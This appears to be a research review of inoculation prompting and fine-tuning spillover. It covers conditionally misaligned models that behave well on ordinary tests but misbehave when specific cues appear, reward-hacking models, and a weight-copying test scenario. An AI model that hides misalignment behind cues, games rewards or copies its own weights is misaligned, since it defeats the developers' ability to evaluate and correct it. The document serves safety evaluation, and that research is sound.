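*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* reports that the desired trait carried over fairly well. The researchers first trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a special mode, marked by an invented token. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice in that mode, with the answers in German, capital letters, Shakespearean prose or verse. Outside the special mode, the model gave less risky advice but still used the new style. German and Shakespearean prose carried over about as well as they did with an ordinary inoculation prompt, but capitals and verse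 carried over less well.

A model can lack a bad trait without having the corresponding good one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tests this with questions about greatest common divisors, where a good model should reject a user's false claim and give the correct answer. Inoculation rarely produced a genuine correction, so a score that counted only agreement with the user would have been misleading. The desired trait needs its own test on ordinary prompts without the training instruction, both within the subject of the training data and outside it.

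### Effects on other undesired traits

In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments on the Hitler persona, seven of ten models called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time after inoculation, but misaligned answers to general questions only fell from 11% to 6%. A developer who tested only for the persona would have thought inoculation had worked almost perfectly.

Treating one bad behaviour can also reduce others. In the midtraining experiments, documents about AI systems that deceive people or resist control later reduced risky advice, although they were not about such advice. However, documents about an AI system that, in the special mode, relates everything to baking or the Golden Gate Bridge also reduced it.

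| Subject of the documents | Drop in misalignment on questions like the training data | Drop on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour | 31.5 points | 20.3 points |
| Baking, the Golden Gate Bridge or unchanged good behaviour | 9.3 points | 13.3 points |

On other questions, about two thirds of the improvement would therefore have occurred even with documents that never describe unsafe behaviour. These figures come from supervised fine-tuning. With reinforcement learning, the documents on harmless subjects did not reliably limit the misalignment.

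A developer can measure this kind of spillover with a fixed set of tests for untreated traits, chosen before training. The midtraining researchers used six, including questions about the model's goals, a set of forbidden requests, and a scenario in which the model could copy its own weights. Choosing the tests in advance prevents the developer from noticing only the traits that happened to improve.

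### Conditional misalignment

The most serious spillover affects prompts that a developer is unlikely to test. Dubiński and colleagues call a model *conditionally misaligned* if it behaves well on ordinary prompts but badly on prompts that contain cues from the training data.

In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish included something poisonous and every other dish was safe. A developer whose rule treated some topics and left others would end up with much the same data if the rule corrected all the dangerous recipes except those for fish. The researchers then asked the model the eight standard questions about misalignment, along with versions that mentioned fish or the sea, and sampled 100 answers to each.

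With 20% fish recipes, the model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. It gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make money fast in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. These rates are modest, but neither question was about cooking. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness, which therefore did not detect the misalignment.

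The experiments that mixed insecure code with harmless chat show that reducing the amount of bad data can help very little. The cue was an instruction in the system prompt to give the answer as a Python string.

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o with the cue | GPT-4.1 with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Without the cue, the rate never exceeded 0.4% for GPT-4o or 2.1% for GPT-4.1 at any share of insecure code up to 90%. Cutting the insecure code from 90% to 20% of the data lowered GPT-4o's rate with the cue by less than 3 points. On some questions, the rate was higher with less insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained extra models to check this and concluded that it was not noise.

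A similar problem remains when the training data gives a good reason for the bad answers. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code presented as educational gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question had a similar educational framing, and almost never otherwise. For GPT-4o trained on the same data, the rate reached only 0.3%.

Inoculated models can also give misaligned responses to harmless instructions. After training GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the prompt about a malicious, evil assistant, Dubiński and colleagues tested it with system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The truth-seeking prompt caused substantial misalignment in the inoculated model, but not in the original model or one trained on secure code. The misalignment rate reached 31% across the system prompts they tried.

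A cue can be as broad as the type of task. Dubiński and colleagues cite work at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who gave further safety training to models that had learned to cheat in reinforcement learning. Misalignment disappeared in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the models acted as agents.

These results don't imply that the treatments made the models worse. GPT-4o trained on insecure code without any treatment is already sensitive to cues, with a misalignment rate of 20% on ordinary questions and 65% on questions that evoke coding. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training lowers the loss partly by changing the model's behaviour in general and partly by changing it in specific contexts. The treatments mostly remove the general change. They often lower the misalignment rate on questions with cues too, though not for the Hitler persona.

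The midtraining experiments used an invented token to try to avoid this problem, since no user would type it by accident. But ordinary words with related meanings also worked as cues. The researchers tested the prompt "You are an AI assistant" with and without the name of a mode.

| Mode named in the prompt | Misalignment on questions like the training data | Misalignment on other questions |
|---|---|---|
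| None | 21% | 17% |
| Sandbox | 38% | 27% |
| Simulation | 43% | 33% |
| Quarantine | 51% | 37% |

Without midtraining, a model fine-tuned with the same instructions had rates of 49% and 41%. The single word "quarantine" therefore undid nearly all the benefit of midtraining. Before fine-tuning on risky advice, none of the four prompts produced more than 2% misalignment, so the words alone do not cause the misalignment.

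In another experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward risky advice and precise formatting together. Formatting instructions alone then brought back some misalignment in the midtrained models. The same instructions barely affected models with an ordinary inoculation prompt, which suggests a simple prompt can leave fewer cues than a more elaborate treatment.

### Whether inoculation removes a trait or hides it

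In a 2026 online post, one researcher tried to answer this by looking at a model's activations. The researcher fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad medical advice with four choices of system prompt, then tested it without a system prompt on 41 non-medical questions.

| System prompts in training | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 37.4% |
| "You are a malicious, evil assistant." | 3.6% |
| 2,500 rephrasings of that sentence | 16.7% |
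| Irrelevant facts, such as that Iceland has no mosquitoes | 14.3% |

The original model had a rate of 3.7%, so by this measure the malicious prompt worked completely. The researcher then measured how far each model's activations had moved in the direction associated with misalignment. When the models were given their training prompts again, all three inoculated models moved about halfway back towards the misaligned model. The model trained with the malicious prompt also seemed to have learned none of the bad medical advice, but with that prompt restored, it gave such advice as readily as the model trained without inoculation. The post concludes that the misalignment was mostly suspended, not removed.

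The evidence from activations is weaker than it looks. The activations of a model trained on correct medical advice also moved more than halfway towards those of the misaligned model, even though it behaved well. The direction therefore reflects both misalignment and learning about medicine, and the researcher had to adjust for this. The study also covers only one model and one dataset.

The results on general questions are more favourable to inoculation. With the malicious prompt restored, the inoculated model gave misaligned answers to 36.8% of the standard questions. The original model, which had not been trained on bad advice, did so 39.7% of the time with the same prompt, so inoculation had not added to the prompt's effect. A test of conditional misalignment therefore needs to include the original model under the same prompts.

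The irrelevant facts were more dangerous. In the model trained with such facts, one of them raised misalignment from 0.4% to 22.6%, compared with 0.2% in the original model. Four new facts, about subjects such as pianos and the Sahara, raised it to between 17% and 24%. Real system prompts contain many plain statements, such as the date or the user's subscription, which might accidentally trigger misbehaviour in this model. The researcher recommends a prompt that honestly describes the bad behaviour.

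Defenders of inoculation cite results that hiding alone would not explain. In another online discussion, a commenter noted that the inoculated models of Tan and colleagues still wrote insecure code without the prompt, but were not broadly misaligned. If the prompt had only tied the learned behaviours to a context, the insecure code should have disappeared too. The commenter guessed that inoculation and context each account for about half of the effect. However, the Qwen model lost both the narrow and the broad behaviour, so how much each contributes probably depends on the model and the data.

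The placebo comparison in *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also supports the defenders. But Dubiński and colleagues cite an experiment by Bejjani (2026) on a small Llama model in which the prompts that inoculated best were also the strongest cues for misalignment afterwards.

Dubiński and colleagues accept that inoculation can be worthwhile. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues suggest several reasons why it may work better there than in their own experiments, including that the model learns from answers it wrote itself and from the reasoning behind them. When they trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on another model's answers with the reasoning included, the misalignment rate under the inoculation prompt was 3.1%, compared with 18.4% in the original setup without reasoning.

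They also suggest that cheating on a test is less closely associated with evil than insecure code or a Nazi persona is, which would make it easier to separate from general misalignment. However, the tests by MacDiarmid and colleagues did not include the training prompt. When they rewrote the prompts of finished episodes and used supervised fine-tuning instead, misalignment remained, especially in agent tasks. This matters for the treatments described here, which also change finished examples.

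### When clean data strengthens bad data

Bad examples that seem harmless when tested alone can have an effect once clean examples are added. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found this in several settings, including one with an inoculation prompt.

Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking, all with an inoculation prompt. Under that prompt, the trained model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, only slightly more than the original model's 4.3%. They then trained it on a mixture in which most examples were good answers to similar tasks, with an ordinary assistant prompt. The rate under the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7%, although the mixture contained far fewer bad examples. Under the ordinary prompt it was 4.5%, about the same as before training. A new prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt also raised misalignment, to 9.5%.

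Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a simple regression. Suppose the strength of the trait is

b₁ × task + b₂ × cue

where *task* is 1 for prompts like the training tasks, and *cue* is 1 for prompts with the inoculation prompt. In the bad data both are always 1, so the data determines only the sum b₁ + b₂. Training favours small changes to the model, and the task is a much larger part of each example than the cue, so nearly all of the trait becomes linked to the task. A general question with the cue doesn't resemble the task, so the trait does not appear. Clean examples show the same task without the trait, which forces b₁ towards zero. The model can then explain the bad examples only through the cue.

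The explanation fits the finding that similar clean data matters most. The rate was 9.7% when the researchers replaced the clean answers with general instructions, and 6.0% when they replaced them with maths problems. The regression is only a rough account, and it doesn't explain why enough bad data can pass on a trait without any clean data.

Clarke and colleagues saw the same pattern with a harmless historical persona and in a small image classifier, so it is not specific to misalignment. Their language experiments used only two small models and mostly trained a small set of added weights. In the inoculation experiment, they reported results from the point in each training run where misalignment under the inoculation prompt was highest, so the size of the increase may be a poor guide to what a developer would see in a finished model.

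The effect also depends on how strongly the bad data misaligns the model. Risky financial advice made a model misaligned on every prompt, and adding a cue and general instructions confined the misalignment to prompts with the cue. Clean data can therefore hide misalignment that would otherwise be obvious, or produce conditional misalignment where there would otherwise be almost none.

### Rules that leave some bad examples untreated

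A developer's own rewrites can create this contrast. Suppose the budget covers rewriting the bad answers in 15 of 20 topics. The other five topics still have bad answers, and the examples are otherwise similar, so topic now perfectly predicts whether an answer is bad, as fish did in the recipes. An example's source or format can also become a predictor, for example if the rule happens to leave all the bad examples from one contractor untreated.

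An alternative is to spread the budget and rewrite three quarters of the answers in every topic. The topic then doesn't predict whether an answer was rewritten, but if the bad answers are redundant, the remaining quarter may be enough to preserve the trait everywhere. None of the experiments above compares these two approaches, but a developer could do so with a few runs of each at the same budget, testing on both ordinary questions and questions with cues from the untreated examples.

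Clarke and colleagues warn specifically about inoculating only the bad examples, because the prompt then separates bad examples from otherwise similar ones. Stratified inoculation does this. It reduced leakage in tests by Dymkiewicz and colleagues, but those tests left out prompts that ask for the undesired trait, so they cannot show whether stratified inoculation strengthens the trait under the inoculation prompt. The risk is smaller if real users are unlikely to write anything like that prompt.

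Clarke and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, removing features that reveal where an example came from, such as templates and tags, before mixing data from different sources. Tan and colleagues tested another defence on data in which a special token appeared with insecure code but never with secure code. They told the model in every example, secure or insecure, that it was malicious only when an unusual token appeared. This greatly reduced misalignment when later prompts contained the token, and the developer did not need to know the token or find the insecure examples. A prompt about malice that did not mention an unusual token was much less effective, so the developer has to suspect that this kind of cue exists.

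Developers have to test the full dataset after treatment. If they test a batch of bad examples alone and find no effect, they cannot conclude that the examples are safe to leave in, because the rest of the data may change what a model learns from them.

### What to report

Most spillover measurements need no extra training, since the developer can run them on the models already trained to test the rule. The developer should report each result with the share of examples treated, the number of runs and a confidence interval. If time is short, the developer should test prompts with cues from the untreated bad examples before adding more standard questions, because a model can do well on any number of standard questions and still be conditionally misaligned.

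| What to measure | Prompts to use | What to compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, indirect and total effects on the undesired trait | New prompts like treated examples and like untreated examples | Runs without treatment |
| Overall effect | The same prompts, weighted by how often users are likely to ask them | Runs without treatment, and runs that treat a random choice of the same size |
| Broad misalignment | Standard questions unlike any of the training data | Runs without treatment |
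| Desired trait | Ordinary prompts, within the subject of the data and outside it | Runs without treatment, and the original model |
| Other undesired traits | A fixed set of tests chosen before training | Runs without treatment, and the original model |
| Conditional misalignment from untreated examples | Standard questions with the topic, format or source of those examples as a cue | Runs without treatment and the original model, with the same cues |
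| Conditional misalignment from an inoculation prompt | Standard questions with the exact prompt, a rewording, its opposite and an irrelevant statement | Runs with a placebo prompt and the original model, with the same prompts |
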